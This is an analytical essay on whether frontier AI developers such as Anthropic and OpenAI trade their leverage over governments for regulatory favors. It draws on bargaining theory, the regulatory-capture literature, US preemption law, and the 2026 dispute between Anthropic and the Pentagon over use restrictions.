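# How frontier AI companies use their leverage over governments, and whether they spend it on regulatory favors

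## What leverage over a government is and what companies can ask for in return

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments regulate these companies and also want models for soldiers and civil servants, domestic data centers, and early information about what the technology can do. In 2026, two of the companies held back something a government wanted. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI said it would go ahead with Stargate UK, a data center project in Britain, when regulation and energy costs were right.

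Anthropic was defending a use restriction, a term in a contract or usage policy that bars a customer from using a model for certain purposes, while OpenAI was describing the policies under which it would invest. But each company had something that a government wanted and might struggle to get elsewhere. The question is whether a company that can refuse a government will use that position to get things for itself, such as weaker safety rules or cheaper electricity, and whether any company has done so.

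### Leverage and outside options

Leverage is the ability to get concessions because the other side would lose more than you if the deal fell through. A party's outside option is what it would get without the deal. For a government that wants an AI model, this is usually the next-best supplier, minus the cost of switching. Switching can be expensive because someone has to clear the new software for secure networks, rebuild the tools that relied on the old model and retrain the staff.

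Substitutability is how easily a government can replace one developer's model with another's. It depends on the job as much as on the model. If three models summarize documents about equally well, a ministry can insist on its own terms with any of the three developers, because it can switch to another. If only one model is cleared to run on a classified network, its developer has a strong bargaining position there, even when rivals match it on every public benchmark. That position may not last, since the rivals can get clearance too.

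Some governments have far more alternatives than others when they bargain with an AI company. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models, according to figures in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Almost every other state gets its frontier AI through programming interfaces and cloud services, so a foreign company's business decisions or a foreign government's rules can cut off its access. Britain therefore has a much weaker bargaining position than the United States, and lessons from one may not apply to the other.

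Unlike an ordinary customer, a government can also regulate markets, control strategic inputs and impose costs, as *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out, although private firms still decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. The company's outside option therefore matters as much as the government's, and a developer that stands to lose its largest customer or its supply of chips can't demand much.

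### Structural and instrumental power

Political scientists who study business distinguish two sources of influence. Instrumental power comes from deliberate efforts such as lobbying, donations, hiring former officials and campaigning. Structural power is the influence a company has because officials depend on its investment or services, even when it does not lobby. The older literature was mostly about investment. For example, a minister may drop a business tax increase for fear that firms might close plants and the laid-off workers would vote against the government. Frontier AI adds a dependence on services. An agency that relies on one company's model for its daily work has a reason to avoid conflict with that company.

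Structural power and lobbying are hard to separate in practice. Babic argues in *How does business power operate?* that structural power works through what policymakers believe about a company's position, and companies can spend money on shaping those beliefs. Structural power also doesn't guarantee a win. Babic's main case is a Dutch plan to abolish the tax on dividends, which failed in 2018 in an unexpected defeat for big business. The prospect of lost investment can put a subject on a government's agenda, but lobbyists are the ones who tell the government which concession companies want. Registered lobbying in Washington cost $3.4 billion in 2018, yet an essay on corporate power in American Affairs argues that lobbying doesn't fully explain how much influence corporations have.

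AI companies openly combine instrumental and structural power. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes companies' pleas to the US government for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation. It also quotes Anthropic's warning, in a policy submission, that authoritarian regimes "are already actively courting American AI companies". Sending the government a submission is an ordinary use of instrumental power, but the warning gets its force from structural power, because it reminds officials that companies could go elsewhere.

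### Ordinary lobbying and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is regulation coming to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. People often use the phrase for any corporate influence they dislike, which makes it close to useless. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, which requires both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that produced it. By this definition, it isn't capture when a company lobbies for a good rule and gets it, when it lobbies for a bad rule and fails, or when officials come up with a bad rule on their own. Some industry participation is desirable on this view, since regulators need the industry's technical knowledge.

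The first half of the test is harder to apply. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions, excluding anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The experts named 14 distinct goals for AI regulation. Someone who puts innovation first and someone who puts preventing harm first will disagree about whether a given law is a case of capture, even if they agree on who lobbied whom.

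Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, gives three conditions that make regulatory capture more likely in AI: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. The argument starts from an old point about incentives, that a few large firms each have a lot riding on a rule, while the public's stake is spread so thin that hardly anyone organizes around it. Fast-moving technology makes this worse, because officials need technical fluency to ask useful questions, and agencies struggle to hire and keep people who have it. Even good technical staff won't know how a company tunes its systems after release or weighs its tradeoffs. So officials turn to the companies for help, and the companies have an incentive to recommend standards that match what they already do and that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

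None of this requires bribery or bad faith. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that capture need not be corrupt, but argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that keep competitors out, and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. This is a real objection to the idea that incumbents ask for strict rules. It has less force against the concern, shared by most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none.

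The two versions have opposite implications for policy. Dickinson treats the danger of capture as a reason to pass fewer technology-specific laws and to rely on the general law of contracts, fraud and injury. Many of the interviewed experts thought capture might itself lead to an absence of AI regulation. A company that wants to avoid regulation can therefore cite the risk of capture as an argument against it, and Wei and colleagues question whether some corporate accusations of capture are sincere.

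Most of the study's interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They were interviewed before nearly all the disputes of 2025 and 2026, so their views are weak evidence about those disputes. The study's framework includes "private threats", the mechanism that matters most for leverage, as a way to shape officials' incentives, but the researchers set them aside, along with bribes, as less relevant to the United States. A developer that quietly told an agency it would withdraw its model unless it got a favor would be making such a threat.

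### Five things a company can ask for

A regulatory favor is a decision by a government that benefits a company or its industry and that the company sought. The term is neutral about whether the decision was a good one. Five kinds matter most here:

- Preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law, takes an act of Congress, and the cost falls on the states that lose the power to legislate and on the residents whom their laws would have protected.
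- Changes to safety rules can come from Congress, a federal agency or a state legislature, and the public carries the extra risk if the rules are too weak, while smaller competitors carry the compliance costs if they are too heavy.
- Contracts come from whichever agency runs the procurement, the process by which a government buys goods and services, and taxpayers bear the cost of a bad one, as do the suppliers who lost the business.
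- Power and land for data centers depend on local zoning authorities and utility regulators, with national governments sometimes adding subsidies or public land, and the neighbors and other electricity customers may end up paying.
- Export policy, the rules on which chips and models may go abroad, belongs in the United States to the president and the Commerce Department, and loosening it can put national security at risk, while tightening it costs chip sellers and foreign buyers.

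No single official can grant all five kinds of favor. The people who negotiate a military contract can't pass a preemption statute, and a senator who can vote for one has no authority over a county zoning board. This makes trades across categories harder to arrange. Such a trade seems most plausible when a president takes a personal interest and can pressure several agencies. A favor that soon follows a dispute is also weak evidence of a trade, unless someone made one conditional on the other.

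Companies also differ in what they want, so a favor to one part of the industry can easily burden another. The National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) lists federal preemption, regulatory certainty and voluntary frameworks among the industry's core goals, but adds that the industry has no single viewpoint. Large incumbents often support some regulation, such as licensing for powerful AI tools. Startups generally want lighter regulation because compliance costs could bankrupt them before they make a profit.

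### Federal and state law in the United States

Most of the disputes are American, and in the United States both the federal government and the states can regulate AI. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law wins when the two conflict. *Federal Preemption* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) explains the two ways Congress can use this rule. Preemption is express when a statute explicitly says that states may not regulate something. It is implied when the statute's structure and purpose show that Congress intended to override state law. That can happen because federal regulation fills the whole field, as with nuclear safety, because nobody could obey both laws at once, or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

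Preemption also varies in strength. Under floor preemption, as Duke University (2022) defines it, federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states protect their water more than the federal standard requires, but not less. Under ceiling preemption, states may not go beyond the federal rule.

A federal floor leaves an AI company facing the federal rule plus whatever California or New York adds, while a ceiling gives it one rule for the whole country and caps how strict that rule can get. Because a ceiling provides both uniformity and leniency, a company's request for "one national standard" doesn't show which of the two it wants. Compromises are possible. When Congress overrode state limits on car emissions in 1967, it let only California seek a waiver, and carmakers found that they could live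 with two standards.

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviews a century of earlier technologies and finds that Congress usually replaces the state laws it removes with a federal rule. It also notes that the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field without a federal scheme that regulates the private actors in it. But the replacement can be much weaker than the state law. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a statute that barred such state laws and substituted a far weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the Vermont law was flawed, since expert consensus held that the food posed no additional risk. Whether or not the state laws are sound, the important question about a preemption bill is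 what it would put in their place.

A president can't override state AI laws alone. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that sought a "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to take a series of steps toward it. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), only the Justice Department met the deadline, by setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) calls the success of those challenges "far from certain." The framework that the White House released in March asked Congress to override the state laws. According to the National Law Review's summary, even that framework would let states control where data centers go and their own purchases of AI, so a company that won preemption on those terms would still have to deal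 with local officials over land.

The bills in Congress mostly pair preemption with new duties for companies. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft from September goes further in both respects. It would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but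 none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

### The main companies and agencies

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta and SpaceX's AI division also train large models. Microsoft and Amazon sell much of the cloud computing that AI runs on, and Nvidia designs most of the chips. In the United States, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, buys AI for the military, and the General Services Administration buys it for civilian agencies. The Commerce Department licenses chip exports and has a center that tests AI models. The Justice Department challenges state AI laws in court. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology does most of the bargaining with companies. In the European Union, the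 Commission enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.

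## The case that a company able to refuse a government will also seek favors

A company that can afford to refuse a government can also set conditions for agreeing. The argument that frontier developers will use this position to win regulatory favors has five premises:

1. A refusal works only if the state can't cheaply replace the company.
2. The same dependence gives the company concessions to claim.
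3. The company can take those concessions as use restrictions or as regulatory favors.
4. The company's owners gain more from favors.
5. Officials find favors cheaper to grant. The public pays for a favor such as preemption, while a use restriction limits what the officials themselves can do.

A company can seek favors without anyone in it being corrupt. Its managers answer to owners, so if they have leverage over a government, they have a reason to trade it for whatever benefits the company most. This can happen even if the original refusal was sincere. A company might turn down surveillance work on principle one year, learn from the dispute how badly the government needs its model, and ask for help with state laws the next.

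### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a state values a company's model at 100. The next-best model, after the cost of switching, is worth 60 to it. The company makes a profit of 10 if it supplies the model on ordinary terms, and nothing if the talks fail. A deal therefore leaves the state 40 better off and the company 10 better off, a surplus of 50 to divide.

If the company and the state split the joint gain of 50 equally, each gains 25. The company already has its profit of 10, so the other 15 has to come from state concessions. The state ends up with 85, still 25 more than the replacement would give it.

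Now suppose a rival improves and the replacement is worth 85. The surplus falls to 25, each side gains 12.5, and the concessions drop to 2.5, even though the company's own model is as good as before.

Retaliation can have the same effect. Suppose the replacement is again worth 60 to the state, but the state can punish a refusal, say by barring the company from other government work, at a cost of 30 to the company and 5 to itself. If the talks fail, the state has 55 and the company has lost 30, for a combined total of 25. A deal gives them a combined 110, so the surplus is 85. The company's half is 42.5, which takes it from minus 30 to 12.5. Of that, 10 is profit, so the concessions are again 2.5.

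In every case the concessions equal half the difference between what the state would lose from a failed deal and what the company would lose:

| Situation | State's loss if talks fail | Company's loss if talks fail | Concessions to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement worth 60 | 40 | 10 | 15 |
| Replacement worth 85 | 15 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Replacement worth 60, state can retaliate | 45 | 40 | 2.5 |
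| Replacement worth 85, state can retaliate | 20 | 40 | −10 |

When the state has both a good replacement for the company and a way to retaliate against it, the company makes the concessions and gives up its entire profit.

The arithmetic assumes an equal split, which is a convention of bargaining theory, and a state that can wait longer than the company would probably get more than half. The state's threat to retaliate matters only if the company believes the state would accept its own loss of 5. Real negotiators also don't know exactly what the other side stands to gain or lose, so talks can collapse even when a deal would have helped both sides, and some public refusals may just be failed negotiations.

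Another assumption in the example is that the state loses exactly what the company gains from a concession. If officials bear only half the loss and the public bears the rest, a favor worth 30 to the company is a loss of only 15 to the officials. That gap is the main reason to expect the two sides to settle on favors.

### Older theories of dependence and power

The idea that one side can turn another's dependence into political power comes from the study of trade. Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) describes how a large country can steer trade toward smaller partners and later exploit their dependence, because an interruption would hurt them more than the large country. Few economists noticed the book at the time, but the economist Barry Eichengreen credits it with founding "geoeconomics", a field that has recently become popular again.

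A developer could follow the same steps with a government by selling cheaply at first, waiting while agencies rebuild their work around its model, and then raising its demands. The waiting period matters most because, as Herrera (2026) explains in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, a technology becomes infrastructure once others organize their work around it and can't replace it without serious disruption.

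But unlike Hirschman's large country, an AI company has no army or customs service. In some ways the company is the smaller partner, especially if the government is its biggest customer. Dependence also provokes resistance, and a ministry that resents relying on one supplier has a reason to pay for a second. The weaker side may want its freedom more than the stronger side wants control, and it can focus on the relationship while the stronger side has dozens of others to manage.

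In 1977 the political scientist Charles Lindblom applied similar thinking to business and government, describing what he called the privileged position of business. Officials need investment and jobs, but in a market economy they can't order companies to provide them. They have to offer inducements, so they consider what business wants before anyone lobbies them. Hans Blokland's essay *Politics is no Match for Business* illustrates this with Tesla's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a factory. Frontier AI seems to fit, since its developers have made a large part of the economy dependent on their success, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?*. A government might go easy on them to protect investment even if it used none of their models.

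That last point is a problem for anyone who cites Lindblom in support of the five premises. Lindblom's mechanism doesn't depend on a company being able to refuse anything. It also applies to business in general, all the time, so it can't explain why companies win some fights and lose others. Banks have long argued that higher capital requirements, which make them rely less on borrowed money, would reduce lending, but British regulators still tightened the requirements after the 2008 crisis.

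In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, Culpepper and Reinke (2014) argue that the 2008 American bailout showed how vulnerable big banks were to government pressure, though many people took it as proof that the banks dominated American politics. Large American banks couldn't defy their regulators because their future income depended on the American market. In Britain, HSBC was able to defeat the government's preferred plan to recapitalize the whole industry because Britain was a relatively small part of its business. American taxpayers got some of the gains when the banks recovered because their government could impose its terms.

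By this reasoning, a developer's leverage depends on both how much the government needs its model and how much of the developer's future that government controls. An American developer with most of its staff, data centers and customers at home resembles the American banks when it deals with Washington, but is closer to HSBC when it deals with London.

Woll (2016), another study of the bank rescues, compared negotiations in several countries and found that differences in lobbying didn't explain the differences in the bailouts. The financial industry was strongest where it didn't act collectively, because its failure to organize its own rescue left the burden to the government. This makes structural power harder to observe, since an AI company might likewise get a favor without asking for one.

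In 2017 the economist Luigi Zingales added a feedback loop, the "Medici vicious circle". Market power gives a company the means and the motive to acquire political power, which can then protect its market position. In the worked example, a favor that hurts rivals leaves the state with a worse replacement for the company. If the replacement's value falls from 60 to 50, the concessions in the next round rise from 15 to 20. This only works for favors that discriminate between companies, such as an exclusive contract or a license that competitors can't get. Preemption also helps rivals, so it wouldn't make any one developer harder to replace.

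In a reply to Zingales, AIER, an American free-market institute, objects that his account overlooks de facto government control of corporations, where economic and political power can merge with the state in charge. The loop may also be easier to break than the word "vicious" suggests. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists developments that could stop governments from restraining AI and classifies them by how hard they would be to undo. It rates company influence as "reversible" and society's dependence on AI as "difficult" to reverse. But Barnett also expects company influence to deepen that dependence.

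### Rivalry with China and the risk of capture

Two recent arguments apply these ideas to AI, though neither quite matches the five premises. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Companies and officials both promote this belief. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote of a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". A month earlier, Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

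Abiri thinks this belief survives because it suits companies, which prefer freedom to accountability, and politicians, who prefer simple stories. Abiri argues that it rests on three false assumptions: that a lead gained by deregulating would last, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer. Against the first, Abiri cites figures from 2025 in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The evidence against the second is weaker. Abiri acknowledges that it comes mostly from research on environmental regulation, and findings about car exhaust rules may not apply to rules on testing AI models. Even if the belief serves companies' interests, the people who hold it may be sincere and may be right.

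If Abiri is right about the politics, rivalry with China makes favors even cheaper for officials to grant. An official who believes that light regulation protects the country doesn't see it as a concession at all. But then a company doesn't need leverage to get it. The least important developer in the country can make the same argument about China as the most important one. The shrinking gap also counts against the premise that the state can't cheaply replace a company. If rivals catch up in months, any one developer's leverage may not last much longer. (A Chinese model is hardly a replacement for the Pentagon, of course, but the same know-how can spread between American companies.)

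The other argument is about what would happen if a single federal agency regulated AI. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, uses public choice economics, which studies the incentives of the individual officials, lobbyists and politicians involved in regulation. Frontier developers could have a lot of influence over such an agency, partly because its staff would tend to defer to their expertise, as Dickinson also warns. This deference would also make the government dependent on a company, though for its knowledge rather than its product, and switching suppliers wouldn't necessarily fix that.

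Ball is at least as worried about lobbying by groups outside the AI industry. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies, which are among the most powerful interest groups in America. A central regulator would give them all one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down. They might, for example, ask that licensed professionals be required to review any AI output that competes with their work. Developers would then be bargaining against groups that also have something to offer officials, and the developers might not win.

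Ball's alternative is itself a trade. Private bodies authorized by the government would certify developers that chose to take part, and those developers would get protection from lawsuits over harm caused by users who misuse their models. A developer that lobbied for this would be seeking a regulatory favor. But a legislature would have written the favor and its conditions into public law, and any developer that met the standard could have it. People who dislike secret deals between companies and agencies could reasonably accept this one.

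### How well the premises hold

The standard measure of market concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, is evidence against the claim that states can't easily replace a developer. The index adds up the squares of the companies' market shares in percent, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates a score of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, roughly what nine companies of equal size would produce. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800. The cloud platforms that host most large training runs score 1,410.

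The markets for AI hardware are more concentrated. One company performs close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, which gives that market a concentration score of 8,100. Only one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three supply nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory. If companies in more concentrated markets have more leverage, the ones to worry about are mostly in the chip supply chain, and some are outside the United States.

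But an index of overall use can mislead. Akimitsu points out that concentration figures are informative only when they cover products that buyers can substitute for one another. A dozen companies may sell models to the public while only one has clearance for a classified network. The index also doesn't measure whether a rival could do the hardest tasks. So whether the premise holds can depend on the contract.

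Even if the state can't replace the company for some important job, the company still has to use that leverage to get the favor it wants. Leverage over one agency may not work on another, since no single official can grant every kind of favor. A president or a defense secretary could lobby Congress for the company, but they would be using influence they might want for something else.

Governments may be better than companies at linking a company's dealings with one agency to its dealings with another. Akimitsu cites work by Clayton and colleagues that models how a dominant state coordinates threats across many economic relationships to extract concessions. The same government can be a company's customer, regulator, prosecutor and source of export licenses. The model doesn't show whether American officials used those powers together in their 2026 conflicts with Anthropic, but it suggests that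 linking separate disputes is a strategy for the stronger side.

Competition between developers weakens the argument further. If one company holds out for better terms, another can take the contract. The industry as a whole would be almost impossible to replace, but developers would have trouble acting together. Ball notes that they risk antitrust investigations just by sharing safety information with each other, and an agreement to withhold models from the government would presumably carry much greater legal risk.

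Competition also affects which favors are worth asking for. Suppose preemption would be worth 30 to the industry, split equally among five companies, so that each gets 6. A company with enough leverage to claim 15 for itself would do better to take it as a more generous contract and leave the lobbying on preemption to a trade association. A company that is hard to replace should therefore use its leverage mostly to get things its competitors can't share. Broad deregulation fits the theory poorly, even though it is the favor that the industry's critics talk about most.

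The premise that owners gain more from favors than from use restrictions is probably true of contracts and subsidies, which bring money straight to the company. A use restriction brings in nothing directly and may lose a customer, but it can benefit the company in other ways. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, some of whom would leave if their work went into autonomous weapons. A hospital or a foreign government may prefer a supplier that has shown it can say no. A company that trades its principles for a tax break could lose the trust of these researchers and customers. It is hard to say how large these benefits are, and they may be small next to a change in the law that affects every model the company sells.

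A company's leaders also have a say, along with its owners. Barnett expects AI companies to select leaders who believe in the upside of building advanced AI and who see enormous personal rewards in continuing. Such people might fight restrictions on development harder than shareholders would. *Architecture Without an Architect?* observes that companies have increasingly accepted the need for regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals, so they may not admit this resistance openly. A leader who believed equally strongly that the technology is dangerous might use the same freedom to ask for stricter rules. The company's choice between restrictions and favors therefore depends on who runs it, which can't be predicted from the five premises.

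The remaining claim, that officials risk little by granting favors, is most convincing when few people are watching. A small change to a procurement rule carries almost no political risk, because the taxpayers who pay for it will never hear about it. Preempting state law is riskier because it takes power away from governors, state legislators and state attorneys general, who are well organized and know how to complain to Congress. Once a dispute is on the front page, the official who grants the favor may lose votes at the next election. British regulators could be tougher on the banks after 2008 partly because banking had become such a prominent public issue.

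Use restrictions don't always limit what officials want to do. An agency that never planned to use a model for mass surveillance loses nothing practical by agreeing not to. It may still object to a supplier telling it what it can do, and can object strongly enough to prevent a deal. Resistance to a restriction therefore depends partly on officials' concern for their authority and pride, which varies a lot from one administration to another. Officials won't always prefer granting a company a favor to accepting its restrictions.

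### The linkage test

The premises are plausible enough to check and too uncertain to assume. The linkage test is a way of checking them against a particular episode. It has five questions:

- What did the government want from the company?
- What did the company ask for?
- Did either side make one conditional on the other?
- Who gained?
- What resulted?

The hardest question is whether a company made supplying its model conditional on getting the favor. The best evidence would be a document or on-the-record statement in which the company set that condition. An official's account of such a demand would be nearly as good. Timing alone proves little, because large companies ask governments for things all the time, and some requests are bound to succeed just after an argument about something else.

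Asking who gained from a decision helps separate leverage from ordinary politics. If the decision benefits every developer, including those the government could easily replace, then the government's dependence on one company probably didn't cause it. Failed requests matter as much as successful ones, but people forget them, which makes companies look more powerful than they are.

The test looks only for explicit trades, which is a serious weakness. If Woll is right that structural power is strongest when an industry does nothing, officials may grant favors that no company set as a condition, and the test would miss them. Comparing cases would partly address this. If officials are lenient because they depend on a company, they should be more lenient toward developers that are hard to replace, and less so once a good substitute appears. Officials citing that dependence as their reason would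 be further evidence.

The thesis would be weaker if the developers hardest to replace got no more favors than the others, or if a company with real leverage used it to demand use restrictions, took losses to defend them, and never asked for anything else. It would also be weaker if explicit trades were rare and most favors could be explained just as well by lobbying or by officials who wanted the policy anyway. Perhaps the most damaging result would be that favors went mainly to companies that gave the government whatever it wanted, since that would mean a company gives up favors by refusing.

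## The case that companies able to refuse protect the public

A company with enough leverage to ask a government for favors can also use it to refuse the government's demands. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars a supplier from certain federal work on security grounds. Anthropic's defenders think a company's power to refuse is worth keeping even if it also lobbies for itself on other matters.

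### Limits that exist only in a contract

An "all lawful purposes" standard restricts the government only as much as the law does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an example in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record is fairly harmless alone, but the government could legally use an AI model to combine them into a picture of anyone's life, and do this for the whole country.

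Rules on weapons can be even easier to change, because some are only department policy. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the Pentagon's January AI memo apparently dropped a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If that reading is right, the Pentagon removed a safeguard without a vote. In March, Strover wrote in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics* (2026) that proposals for guardrails in Congress had made little progress. Without such guardrails, a supplier's terms may be the only limit in force.

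Secrecy weakens the law further. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, Scott Alexander points out that a company could in theory wait for an illegal order and challenge it in court. But the order would probably be so highly classified that the company couldn't mention it. Alexander admits that contract terms have a similar problem, since the Pentagon could promise not to do mass surveillance and then order it anyway. He guesses that the company would refuse and the Pentagon would struggle to sue over a classified program. But the company could refuse only if it found out about the surveillance. A use restriction therefore probably protects the public most before anyone signs, while the company can still walk away.

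A refusal also binds only the company that makes it. OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon, which PauseAI's *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* describes as essentially the one Anthropic had refused. PauseAI campaigns against frontier AI development, so it isn't a neutral judge. After protests and a boycott petition, OpenAI said it would amend the deal so that its systems would not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The word "intentionally" makes this a loose limit. Still, Anthropic's refusal seems to have moved OpenAI's terms closer to Anthropic's, because the public learned from it that there was something to object to.

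### What companies owe a democracy

The philosopher David Silver makes a more general argument in Talking Points Memo's *Anthropic's Fight With the Pentagon* (2026), an essay first published by The Conversation. He thinks a company is responsible mainly to the whole democratic constitutional order, rather than to whichever administration is in office. In his view, this gives it a duty to resist autocratic demands and a duty to warn citizens about things they need to know to govern themselves. Facebook failed in the duty to warn when it withheld its research on Instagram and teenagers' mental health, which the public learned about only through a whistleblower.

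Silver argued earlier, in UBC Magazine's *Businesses have a moral responsibility to stand up to autocrats*, that a business might be excused for giving in when resistance would be completely futile, but that a powerful company doesn't have that excuse. Each company that gives in also makes it harder for universities and law firms to hold out. Silver rejects the objection that competition punishes any firm that gives up profit for principle, because we hold athletes and soldiers to moral standards even though they face competitors too.

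On this view, the leverage that worries critics creates the duty to resist. But Silver is describing what companies should do, while the five premises of the opposing argument are about what they will do. A company can have a duty to resist and still agree not to in exchange for a tax break.

Autonomous weapons make this argument more urgent. An army has always needed many willing soldiers to fire on its own citizens. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei worries about too few "fingers on the button", meaning that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Anthropic's restriction addresses only part of this problem. It would keep a human in the chain of decisions before a lethal strike, but one obedient officer could approve strikes by a thousand drones.

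### Alexander's case against the threats

Alexander, who describes himself as a moderate on weapons, argues from freedom of contract and mostly avoids the question of whether Anthropic was right about them. The Pentagon had signed a contract that included Anthropic's usage policy, then demanded new terms and threatened the company when it wouldn't agree. In his view, a military that doesn't want a supplier's conditions shouldn't sign a contract that includes them. If it has already signed, it can cancel, pay the normal damages, and buy from OpenAI or Google.

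Alexander objects to the threat to cut Anthropic off from every company that does business with the military. Such a cutoff could be fatal to almost any large firm, and an administration could use the threat against any company it disliked. Alexander would have preferred that the government use the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to do defense work. The government would then have had to look authoritarian and take the bad publicity, which Alexander regards as the system working as intended.

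He was too pessimistic in fearing that the designation would need no legal review. A federal judge reviewed it and permanently blocked it on August 27. Her ruling roughly follows the line that Alexander drew. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Pentagon may still reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but it may not punish the company for refusing. This conclusion has support well outside Anthropic's usual allies. At the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, criticized officials for making flimsy security allegations against businesses.

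Alexander concedes that the dispute might be a national security issue if there were no other AI companies. So his defense works best for a company the government can replace, whose refusal wouldn't stop the government from doing much. If the government can't replace a company, that company's refusal could stop it, but Alexander can no longer answer that the government should just buy from someone else.

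### Is lobbying easier to undo?

Defenders can reply that even if a company uses its position to get favors, the damage is usually repairable, while the harms that a refusal could prevent may not be. Congress can repeal a preemption statute, and voters can punish the people who passed it, but a mistaken drone strike is permanent. A file on every citizen's associations is also permanent in practice, because other copies may survive after the official one is deleted. A government with such files could use them against the journalists and opposition politicians who would normally expose it.

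This argument is good for surveillance and weapons, but it is too generous about lobbying, because exposing influence can take months of work. The Flaw's *Dark Money's Dark Magic* quotes a reporter who found it "nearly impossible" to learn who funds certain political nonprofits unless they volunteer the information. Even ordinary contracts can be hard to obtain. The Intercept had to sue for the records behind Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

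Some favors are also hard to reverse. If a company talks a government out of a safety rule and a model then helps someone start an epidemic, restoring the rule won't help the victims. Anyone who takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously, as many of Anthropic's defenders do, can't also assume that bad AI policy is easy to fix. The comparison supports the defenders when the favor is money or land, but much less clearly when it is weaker safety rules.

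### Wiblin's replies to three charges

Rob Wiblin (2026), host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, responds to the main criticisms of Anthropic's supporters in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, an episode recorded on March 25. He begins with the charge of hypocrisy. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had complained that everyone who used to favor government control of AI was now against it. Wiblin replies that it matters how the government uses that control, just as someone can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes.

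Supporting safety rules for training AI models doesn't commit anyone to supporting mass surveillance, so Andreessen's complaint fails. But Wiblin also says that people may weigh the outcome of a decision against the process that produced it, and he gives no rule for doing so. Suppose a company refused to let the government use its models to enforce pollution laws. Many of Anthropic's supporters would presumably want that company to obey, and they would need a better reason than disliking the result of its refusal.

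The charge of naivety comes from Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Amodei has compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson argues that no government would tolerate a private company with that kind of power. In his view, Anthropic had to accept a subservient position or the government would try to destroy it. Wiblin answers that predicting an abuse doesn't make it acceptable. He also doubts that fear of private power explains what the Pentagon did. He argues that a government with that fear would have gone after the whole industry and asked Congress for new laws, rather than singling out one company over contract terms while offering looser terms to its competitors.

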